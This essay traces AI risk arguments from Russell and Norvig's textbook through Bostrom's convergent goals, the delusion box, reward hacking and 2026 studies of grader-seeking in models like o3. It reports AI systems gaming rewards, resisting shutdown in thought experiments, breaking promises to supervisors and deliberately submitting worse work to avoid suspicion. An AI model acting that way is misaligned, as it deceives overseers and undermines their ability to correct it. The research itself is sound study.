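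Russell and Norvig ask whether an AI system is riskier than ordinary software and consider three sources of risk. The system may misjudge the state of the world. For example, a missile defence system could detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions. The system may also have the wrong utility function. Finally, its learning function may lead it to develop behaviour that nobody intended. They consider this third risk the most serious and the only one unique to AI. The textbook teaches students to build agents that estimate the state of the world, assign utilities and learn, so Russell and Norvig are in effect listing ways their own designs could fail.

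Their example of a wrong utility function is one that has the AI minimize total human suffering over time. People manage to suffer even in paradise, so the AI's best decision is to "terminate the human race as soon as possible". This conclusion depends slightly on how far ahead the AI looks and how much suffering the killing would cause. Suppose that paradise still contains one unit of suffering a year, and that killing everyone would cause 50 units in total. Over a century, paradise would bring 100 units of suffering and extinction 50, so the AI chooses extinction. If it looks only 20 years ahead, paradise would bring 20 units, so it leaves people alone. If it can kill everyone painlessly, extinction causes no suffering, and the AI chooses it however far ahead it looks.

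The example also works only if the agent has adopted the measure as its own goal and can plan. If observers merely scored a vacuum cleaner by how little suffering there was in the world, their scores would not change what it did.

Russell and Norvig then report Yudkowsky's view, from a 2008 paper, that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while recognizing that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. A fixed utility function is therefore not enough. They write that an AI built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote away from women. (This assumes that the AI would have resisted any attempt to update its values, as Omohundro predicted.) But an AI that revises its own values might notice that people think it acceptable to kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, and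 conclude that it is acceptable to kill people for the same reason.

Russell and Norvig describe the challenge as mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties will produce a good result, and they want a system of checks and balances. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that Yudkowsky had said this. Since the textbook explains mechanism design at length in an earlier chapter, the commenter thought that Russell and Norvig had either misread Yudkowsky or were disagreeing with him without saying so. Another reader thought they were only simplifying for students. The commenter's doubt was reasonable at least about Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal, which relies on the goals of a single machine.

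The discussion ends with Omohundro's chess program and a similar example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Minsky suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Russell and Norvig conclude that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself. But Minsky's program could be dangerous without altering itself if it could infer that more computers would help and had some way of getting them.

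The example was at least nine years old by then. Yudkowsky (2001) recalled in an email, *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, that Minsky had used it in a talk in the autumn of 2000, with the whole solar system as the raw material. Yudkowsky tried to answer that a friendly AI would not do this, because that would let a subgoal (more computers) override its supergoal (friendliness). By his account, Minsky cut in, doubting that anybody could properly define friendliness. This is a serious objection to the 2001 design, in which every other goal gets its value from friendliness. *Creating Friendly AI* discusses the scenario as the *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*.

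### The suffering example returns

Writers on AI risk soon borrowed from the textbook in turn. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a MIRI publication, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) asked what would happen if an extremely powerful machine applied a moral theory literally and everywhere. A machine that maximized pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. If it maximized the satisfaction of desires, it might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. If it minimized suffering, it would probably find a painless way to kill everyone. For this last case they cite page 1037 of the textbook's third edition and a 1958 article by the philosopher R. N. Smart, which had already raised the same objection to the moral theory without involving a machine.

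Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind an AI with a utility function that values states of the world. They set aside reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward, because such an agent might seize control of its own reward signal. They also doubted that a reinforcement learning agent could become superintelligent, since it has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware.

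They also looked for utilities in the brain. Economists since Milton Friedman in 1953 had insisted that people act only "as if" they maximize utility, but neuroscientists had since found neurons in primates whose firing rates encode the expected value of the available actions. Depending on the situation, the brain chooses either the action with the highest value or the first one to reach a threshold. The second method is much like Simon's satisficing, so the brain does not always maximize expected value even when it computes it.

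### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended two claims that later writers often cite. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are "orthogonal axes" that can vary independently. He wrote that, in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal", so a superintelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

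He allowed for minor exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is logically possible, so it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy, or that all goals are equally likely.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He illustrated this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man will choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but the man could still be excellent at planning and so count as intelligent by Bostrom's definition.

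This definition makes the thesis easier to defend. Someone who believes that a fully rational being would recognize moral truths and act on them can still accept the thesis, as long as a machine could be very good at planning without being fully rational in that sense. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire also supports it, but Bostrom did not rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

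The textbook's definition of a rational agent already contained something close to orthogonality, since it works for any performance measure that observers choose. Bostrom's final goal differs from a performance measure in that it belongs to the agent.

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns values that are useful as means. Bostrom called such values convergent if "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different goals and in many different situations, and he concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He credited Omohundro's "pioneering" papers with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People fill in their tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

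### The five convergent goals

The first is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often further that goal later if the agent still exists. It therefore has some reason to survive even if its designers gave it no desire to.

The second, goal-content integrity, means keeping one's final goals, though an agent will still change its subgoals as it learns. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. Bostrom thought this more fundamental than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy as long as some copy continues to pursue the goal.

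Omohundro had already pointed out exceptions: an agent might drop part of its utility function to save storage, or change its goals because of how other agents would respond. Bostrom divided the second case in two. An agent whose goals are visible to others might make keeping its promises a final goal, so that others will trust it enough to make deals. Or others may want it to have certain goals, and it may wish to please or frustrate them. Bostrom also repeated Omohundro's case of a utility function that refers to itself, with the more ordinary example of an agent that wants to become compassionate. People sometimes change their values knowingly too, as when a couple who do not much like children decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake.

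A footnote adds a case that depends on the agent's decision rule. An agent that uses evidential decision theory judges an action partly by what it would indicate about the rest of the world. It might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere were doing the same. Bostrom noted that the agent could get the same result by keeping its old goal and always acting as if it had the new one.

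The third convergent goal is cognitive enhancement, since an agent that reasons better and knows more will usually make better decisions. Bostrom cites Russell and Norvig for the standard measure of the value of information, which is the expected value of the best decision with the information minus the expected value of the best decision without it. For the driver choosing between two roads, it was the three and a half minutes that knowing about a jam on route A would save. On this measure, information never has a negative value. Bostrom warns that the model leaves out agents that care about knowledge for its own sake and agents whose minds are visible to others. Intelligence can also use more resources than it is worth. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

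The fourth is better technology, which lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. What counts as better depends on whose values are used to judge it, and the handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms may have had good reasons. The case for seeking better technology is stronger for what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent so powerful that it has no serious rivals.

The last is acquiring resources. With advanced enough technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, and one self-replicating space probe could start colonizing much of the observable universe. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could use distant matter to build defences or to run computers that work out better plans for the planet. Bostrom argued that giving less weight to the far future would not by itself make an agent stop expanding, because it would discount the costs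 of later expansion by the same factor.

### Raising the chance of a goal

Bostrom's argument starts with an agent that has a final goal and is good at working out how to achieve it. If staying switched on or having more computers makes success more likely, the agent has a reason to want those things. This reasoning doesn't use the expected utility theorem, and the agent's preferences may be incomplete in other respects. Omohundro had given a similar argument from foresight and a lasting goal, but he combined it with the claim that avoiding exploitation would turn a machine into a maximizer of expected utility.

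Bostrom was not persuaded by a closely related argument about beliefs, that agents have reason to make their probabilities consistent because a bookmaker could otherwise exploit them. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and up to 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. But an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of correcting its probabilities. Bostrom concluded that agents have no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from their probabilities. He did not apply this reasoning to circular preferences, though it seems he could have.

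An agent that always takes the action most likely to achieve its goal is a simple kind of expected utility maximizer. If an outcome has a utility of 1 when the agent achieves its goal and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of an action is its probability of success. The convergence thesis requires only that the agent prefer a better chance of success when other things are equal, which is a weaker condition.

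Other things are often not equal. The chess robot described earlier can give up one of its 100 expected wins to disable its off switch and remove a 10% risk of shutdown. If it needs all 100 wins, it leaves the switch alone, as before, but if it needs only 95, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%. If its goal is to win as many games as possible, there is no single event whose probability it could raise, so it needs a way to compare 99 certain wins with a 90% chance of 100. Bostrom's argument gives the robot a reason to protect itself in most situations, but other considerations may outweigh that reason. Bostrom was suitably cautious in writing that agents would care about their survival "to some degree".

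Bostrom's most extreme conclusions do rely on maximization. One footnote imagines an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. An expected utility maximizer could go on checking its count forever, and collecting resources for further checks, because each check slightly increases its confidence, provided that no other action has a higher expected utility. An agent that needed to be only 99.9% sure would stop. Maximization also matters for the machine in his conclusion, whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi and which turns on humanity as soon as it expects that this would yield more decimals than cooperating. A machine that needed only a million decimals, and had a safe way of getting them, might have no reason to turn on humanity.

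### The optimal Bayesian agent

Bostrom gave expected utility a more prominent place in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these arguments to a much larger audience. The first chapter describes an "optimal Bayesian agent", an ideal that no real computer could match. According to *Introspective Bayes*, an essay on this agent, it begins with a probability for every possible world, where a possible world is anything that a computer program could describe as its output. *Notes on “Superintelligence” by Nick Bostrom* (2016), a hostile commentary, mentions its other main parts, a utility function and a way of updating probabilities. If w is a possible world, e is the evidence so far and U is the utility function, the agent's rule is:

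best action after e = the action a with the largest Σ_w P(w | e, a) × U(w)

This formula is nearly the same as the textbook's formula for a rational agent. The agent's initial probabilities replace the built-in knowledge K, and U replaces the performance measure M. Replacing M matters more, because observers apply M from outside, whereas U is the agent's own. The agent also resembles Hutter's AIXI, except that it values states of the world instead of a reward signal.

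The book repeats the two theses from the 2012 paper, and its reasons for them do not depend on this ideal agent. A reader could deny that anyone will ever build such an agent and still accept that a capable planner would have reasons to stay switched on. Formal versions of the convergence thesis came after the book.

### How far the textbook was the source

MIRI said that 1,200 universities used the textbook and that it was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science. These figures show that these writers could have picked up the model from the textbook, but not that they did. Better evidence of influence would be something that appears in both the textbook and the later arguments and is hard to find anywhere else.

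These works show a few traces of the textbook. Muehlhauser and Helm cite its suffering example by page number. Bostrom cites it on the value of information, and in a footnote about computer simulations he uses Russell and Norvig's term "percept sequence". The term "utility function" is much weaker evidence of the textbook's influence, because economists had used it for decades. None of these traces is essential to the arguments about survival or resources. For those arguments, Bostrom credits Omohundro, who had credited microeconomics. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, likewise names Omohundro and Yudkowsky as the inspiration for the argument that advanced AI would act as if maximizing expected utility.

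The conclusions are older than the textbook. Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned about machines that pursue the wrong objective. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* quotes his example of a machine that plays war games by rules that do not match what the country wants. The machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the nation's survival. In the terms Russell and Norvig defined 35 years later, the machine's score is a badly chosen performance measure.

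Muehlhauser collected many more precedents in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline that stops in 1993, two years before the textbook's first edition. In a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, robots ordered to protect people from harm interfere with every part of their lives and lobotomize those who resist. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1970 that switching off a superintelligent machine might not be simple, because it could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. A 1977 novel by Thomas Ryan features a program that tries to preserve itself and acquire resources, and like the other two examples, it does not rely on a theorem about preferences.

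The timeline is limited as evidence because Muehlhauser chose the entries with later arguments in mind and described Ryan's program in Bostrom's vocabulary. One commenter complained that he had cherry-picked the alarming ideas and left out the sceptics. The early works in the timeline show that people could reach these conclusions without the textbook, but not that anyone in the 2000s had read those works.

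Reinforcement learning was another common source. Muehlhauser and Helm took their informal definition of intelligence from Shane Legg, though they rejected his formula because it covered only reward-seeking agents. Nicholas Hay linked this tradition to the textbook. His thesis *Optimal agents* (2005) discusses AIXI and uses utility functions to represent what people want from an agent, which is the role Russell and Norvig give to performance measures. Four years later, they listed him among the contributing writers of their third edition.

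On this evidence, the textbook probably did more to spread the model and make the worries respectable than to originate either. One reader of the LessWrong post about the third edition called it the biggest boost in legitimacy friendly AI had received.

Other parts of the early argument may have been more contested than its model of the agent. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three main features of the argument in *Superintelligence*: a focus on alignment, the assumption that AI capabilities would jump suddenly, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. The sudden jump mattered because it would leave people no time to correct a badly designed system by trial and error, and could make one AI far more powerful than all the others. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later dropped that assumption and still argued that misaligned machines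 could gradually push human values aside.

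## Badly specified rewards, from the 1995 vacuum cleaner to current models

In their 1995 footnote about the cleaner that brings in dirt, Russell and Norvig drew the general lesson that "you often get what you ask for." How clean the floor is would be a better measure than how much dirt is removed, but it is harder to determine.

Suppose the cleaner has 100 steps and a single square, which starts with one unit of dirt. At each step it either sucks up the dirt or dumps a unit of dirt on the floor. If the score is the amount of dirt sucked up, a cleaner that sucks at every step scores 1, while one that alternates between sucking and dumping scores 50. If the score is the number of steps that end with a clean floor, the first cleaner scores 100 and the second scores 50.

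Russell and Norvig attributed the trick to a clever agent, but a very stupid one can manage it. A simple reflex agent in this world needs one rule for a dirty square and one for a clean square, so there are only four such programs:

| If dirty | If clean | Units of dirt removed | Steps that end clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| suck | suck | 1 | 100 |
| suck | dump | 50 | 50 |
| dump | suck | 0 | 0 |
| dump | dump | 0 | 0 |

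Anyone who tries all four programs and keeps the one that removes the most dirt will choose one that dumps dirt whenever the floor is clean. That program has no goal and makes no predictions; the person choosing it did all the maximizing. A planning agent that wanted to remove as much dirt as possible would behave the same way for a different reason. Early arguments about AI risk were mostly about that kind of agent, whereas modern training methods work more like the person who keeps the best-scoring program.

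*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The amount of dirt removed does not meet this definition, because switching from the program that only cleans to the one that also dumps dirt raises that amount from 1 to 50 but halves the time the floor is clean.

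### Value learners

A planner may also find a flaw in the way the score reaches it. Legg and Hutter had noticed that a perfect agent in control of its own reward would simply keep it at the maximum. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, concluded that reinforcement learning was the wrong basis for a very intelligent machine. It can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and people do not share that goal. Designers can arrange for reward to follow a clean floor, but the agent will care about the floor only while cleaning it is the best way to get reward. (Dewey's short list of references includes the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook.)

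Dewey proposed value learners instead. A value learner starts out unsure which utility function is the right one, and its designers tell it what would count as evidence. If h is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and U is one of the candidate utility functions, the rule is:

best action after e = the a with the largest Σₕ P(h | e, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

The agent scores each possible future with the utility functions that would look right if that future happened. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's proposal, illustrates why this matters with a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Suppose both are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.05. If the drone judged everything by its present uncertainty, a delivery to either place would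 be worth 0.5, and checking first would lower the total to 0.45. A value learner predicts that it will know which delivery is correct after checking, so it values checking first at 0.95 and chooses to do that.

The inner sum in the formula depends only on h, so it is a utility function over histories. A value learner therefore still maximizes expected utility. Dewey kept the textbook's decision rule and changed what goes into it, as Russell did in later proposals for machines that are uncertain about their objective.

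The weak point is P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence. Suppose the drone's designers treat the customer's final answer as correct, and flying to the office uses 0.3 worth of battery while flying home uses none. Asking gives an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. Talking the customer into saying "home" gives 1, so the drone has a reason to manipulate the person it is supposed to learn from. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) established conditions under which some kinds of agent have this incentive, and described an "indifferent" agent that lacks it.

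Value learners are also hard to approximate. No real machine can examine every possible history, and one that looks only a fixed distance ahead may come into conflict with its later self. One commenter on the forum post compared such a machine to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due just after that. Soon the repayment is less than three years away, and the hedonist starts to worry. The hedonist's earlier self would have seen this worry as a nuisance and wanted to prevent it.

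### The delusion box

At the same 2011 conference, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave Dewey's problem a physical form. They imagined a device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's senses. Along with each ordinary action, the agent sends the box a program, which can replace what the agent would have observed with anything it likes. The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers a reward. Ring and Orseau then asked which of four ideal agents, all patterned on AIXI, would use it:

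- The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes. It programs the box to report the maximum.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal. It has the box produce those observations.
- The prediction-seeking agent gains utility whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It has the box produce something predictable.
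- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Observations that it wrote itself rule out very little, so it does not use the box constantly.

An agent may use the box even if it only suspects that the box exists. Let p be the reinforcement-learning agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p, since the maximum reward is 1. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1. The agent will therefore use the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5 and about 0.91 if r is 0.9. The goal-seeking agent may use the box at a much lower probability, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If faking success takes 2 steps and achieving it takes 10, a probability of 1 in 256 is enough.

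Ring and Orseau next allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. The reinforcement-learning agent can now get full reward for as long as its original code keeps running, so only a change to the code can reduce its reward. In the simple case they analysed, the agent does best by behaving exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. Omohundro had derived self-preservation from the fact that staying on helps an agent pursue its goal. Ring and Orseau's agent preserves itself even though it has abandoned the task its designers set.

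"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This is doubtful as advice about safety. The agent does not tamper with its own observations, but its utility function contains nothing about people, and it would still try to survive so that it could go on learning.

All four agents maximize expected utility, so maximization alone cannot explain why three of them rely on the box. The utility of those three depends on observations that they can forge. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in 2012 that an agent should first infer a model of the world from its experience, and then compute its utility from the state of the world in that model. Suppose a cleaner programs the box to show it a spotless floor. The cleaner's model includes the box and its program, so the cleaner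 still infers that the floor is dirty, and its utility remains low.

Under Hibbard's proposal, designers still have to identify "the floor" in a model that the agent has learned for itself. The proposal also doesn't solve the problem in the 1995 footnote, because the cleaner that dumps dirt is not deluded and really does remove 50 units.

### Objectives that leave something out

By 2016 researchers in mainstream machine learning were writing about the same failures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) criticized discussions of superintelligence as needlessly speculative and presented wrong objectives as a source of ordinary accidents. Its main example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot's objective mentions only the task, it may knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it. Designers can penalize broken vases, but they cannot list everything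 else the robot might damage. Penalizing every change from the room's original state would make the robot resist changes that other people make. Penalizing the robot's power to affect things could even lead it to destroy the vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used "reward hacking" for solutions that score well but defeat the designer's intention. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it can make more of them, much like Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner. If designers reward bleach use because good cleaning takes a lot of bleach, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. A cap on reward would not stop the robot from closing its eyes, since this earns no more than a clean office would.

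Amodei and colleagues applied the same term to an agent that tampers with the sensor that computes its reward, and suggested testing agents in more realistic versions of the delusion box. But an agent can pour away bleach without knowing that its reward comes from a sensor, whereas deliberate tampering requires it to know how the reward works.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a simple model in which a person values L attributes of the world but can include only J of them, fewer than L, in a robot's objective. Resources are limited. They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

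Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers value the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four can't sum to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and quality, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose revenue and quality start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of about 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and quality are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero.

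In this example, the loss stops when the omitted attributes reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's strongest theorem is that the person can end up worse off by any amount, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that gains in the others cannot make up for its fall indefinitely.

Their robot is a black box that keeps improving the proxy, so it could be a planner or a team of engineers who adjust a ranking formula every week and keep whatever raises revenue. The harm depends on how far the improvement goes. The designers would have been better off if the process had stopped when all four attributes were at 5. They can also benefit from rewriting the objective periodically as circumstances change.

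Designers sometimes reward a means as well as an end, a mistake that *Concrete Problems* did not treat separately. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that takes a long time to return to its starting point each time it reaches its goal. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent can reach it once every 1,000 steps, for an average reward of 0.1 per step. If the designers also give the agent 5 for every step it spends at a halfway point, it can stay there and average 5 per step. The vacuum cleaner's measure has a similar fault, since removing dirt is only a means to a clean floor.

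In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider what happens as an agent becomes more capable. Their agent learns how its environment works, then adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, where the proxy depends only on outcomes. They compare a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network with a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function. The first will fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless, while the second will rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two.

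Marklund and colleagues argue that, for a sufficiently capable agent, almost any fixed proxy of this kind leads to catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. They say their results apply to any objective that today's industrial methods produce. But the argument holds only if the trained system maximizes that objective, which is far from obvious.

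### What a trained system learns to pursue

The early arguments often treated "the objective" as one thing. For a system that people train, at least four things can come apart:

- what the designers want, such as a clean house;
- the measure they write down, such as units of dirt removed;
- the reward that drives the training, such as a pulse from a sensor in the dust bag;
- what the trained system pursues, if it pursues anything.

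The cleaner dumps dirt because the measure differs from what its designers want. If the sensor also responds to gravel, the reward differs from the measure, and the cleaner may learn to collect gravel. A system can also earn full reward throughout training but learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. There was nothing wrong with the reward, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so the agent had no reason to distinguish the coin from its location and learned to run to the right.

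AIXI cannot fail in this way because it maximizes expected reward by definition. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objected that people had applied this picture to trained systems, which it generally does not fit. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In the training methods the essay covers, reward is a number that the algorithm uses to strengthen the computations behind the agent's actions. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments concern trash and bins, so training strengthens those computations. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about buttons,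 and less trash would reach the bin.

Turner also rejected the argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce systems that seek it. Training selects equally for whatever accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but most people pursue other things. Some theorems guarantee convergence on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent explores thoroughly, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

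In the discussion under Turner's essay, Paul Christiano replied that, at least for a system that understands the world well, choosing actions expected to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so he expected training to select for reward-seeking over time. The reward-seeking policy does better wherever reward and task differ, and equally well elsewhere. Lukas Finnveden pointed to training on human ratings, where an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. An agent that already cares about the task and understands its own training may avoid trying things that would change what it cares about.

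*When is reward ever the optimization target* also objects that a training algorithm with no model of reward can still produce a system that plans to get reward. Evolution similarly produced people who plan, although it does no planning itself.

These replies do not refute Turner's logical point that high reward in training does not imply that a system wants reward. What systems learn is an empirical question, and Turner admitted to not having analysed language models, which learn from a huge amount of text before their reinforcement learning begins. This exception has become very important because a language model has read about rewards and graders before it gets its first reward, whereas the trash robot knew nothing about its button at first.

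### Evidence from language models

It is difficult to tell from behaviour whether a model is trying to do its task or to please its grader, the automated process that scores its output, because the two look the same when the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to distinguish them by changing what models believed about the grader. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

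They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. If f is the style in question, the measure is:

grader gap = how often the model uses f when the grader prefers it − how often it uses f when the other authority prefers it

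Using two copies matters because documents about a style might make a model use that style more, regardless of who they say prefers it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly because models often suspect a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the grader's preference and the user's as a test and sided with the user.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor grew as training went on. The gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more obedient.

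They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 percentage points rather than 78. The late snapshot had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents about rewarding task completion changed its behavior little, while those about rewarding honesty made it much more honest.

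As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had deliberately trained to hack their rewards. For one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap changed much less, but Redwood also judged that this model had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

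The results support Christiano's prediction that training will favor systems that model their reward. They do not show that o3 met Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, though one transcript comes close. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues say they chose striking transcripts. Their measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. They studied snapshots without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

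Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may learn to mark difficult software tests as "skip" without ever thinking about a grader. Another may think about the grader constantly and still behave well as long as the grader is good. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on reward hacking in production training. Højmark and colleagues, summarizing this and related work, write that training models on overt hacks made them behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits the hack, reduces this effect but does not reliably remove it.

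Højmark and colleagues also describe evidence from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader. Claude Mythos once obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that simply maximized its score would have submitted the correct answers, unless it expected to be caught. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had mainly been trying to learn how they were scored.

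Training may teach models to seek more than a grader's approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons to expect reward-seeking apply equally to other motives that help a model get selected. For instance, a model that wanted to be deployed would have a reason to score well in training, and might act differently after deployment.

### What selection can produce without foresight

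Selection can directly strengthen only what a system has already done in training. Selection on a flawed score is therefore enough to produce a failure that the system is likely to stumble on, such as the vacuum cleaner dumping dirt. Tampering can arise the same way. A robot that happens to bump its own reward button early in training will become more likely to press it again, so Turner advised keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do.

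A robot that goes for the button at the first opportunity, without ever having touched it, must be able to predict the result and must want the reward or something the reward brings. But it need not be a maximizer. If it would settle for any plan with a reward of at least 0.9, the first such plan it finds may well be to program the delusion box. Maximization is essential to arguments like that of Marklund and colleagues, where catastrophe comes from searching a vast range of strategies for the one with the highest score.

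The late o3 snapshot does not fit neatly on either side. It adjusted its behaviour to suit a grader it had learned about only from invented documents, though no grader had ever rewarded it for doing so. Selection had apparently produced a system that takes account of whoever is scoring it, and such a system can exploit a flaw in a new score the first time it encounters that flaw.

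## 2014 to 2021: the textbook's authors revise their own model

The first edition of the textbook ends with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls that the section raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but offered no firm conclusion. By the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig had concluded that the standard model, in which people give a machine a complete objective and the machine optimizes it, was "probably not the right model in the long run", though it had guided AI research from the start.

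### What the standard model takes for granted

Russell and Norvig objected that people can seldom supply a complete objective. Chess and shortest-path problems come with one, but driving does not. A car that put safety above everything would stay in the garage, so its designers have to decide how much risk to accept to reach the destination, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake. They cannot settle all this in advance. In a laboratory they can reset the system and correct the objective, but they may not be able to do so once the system is out in the world.

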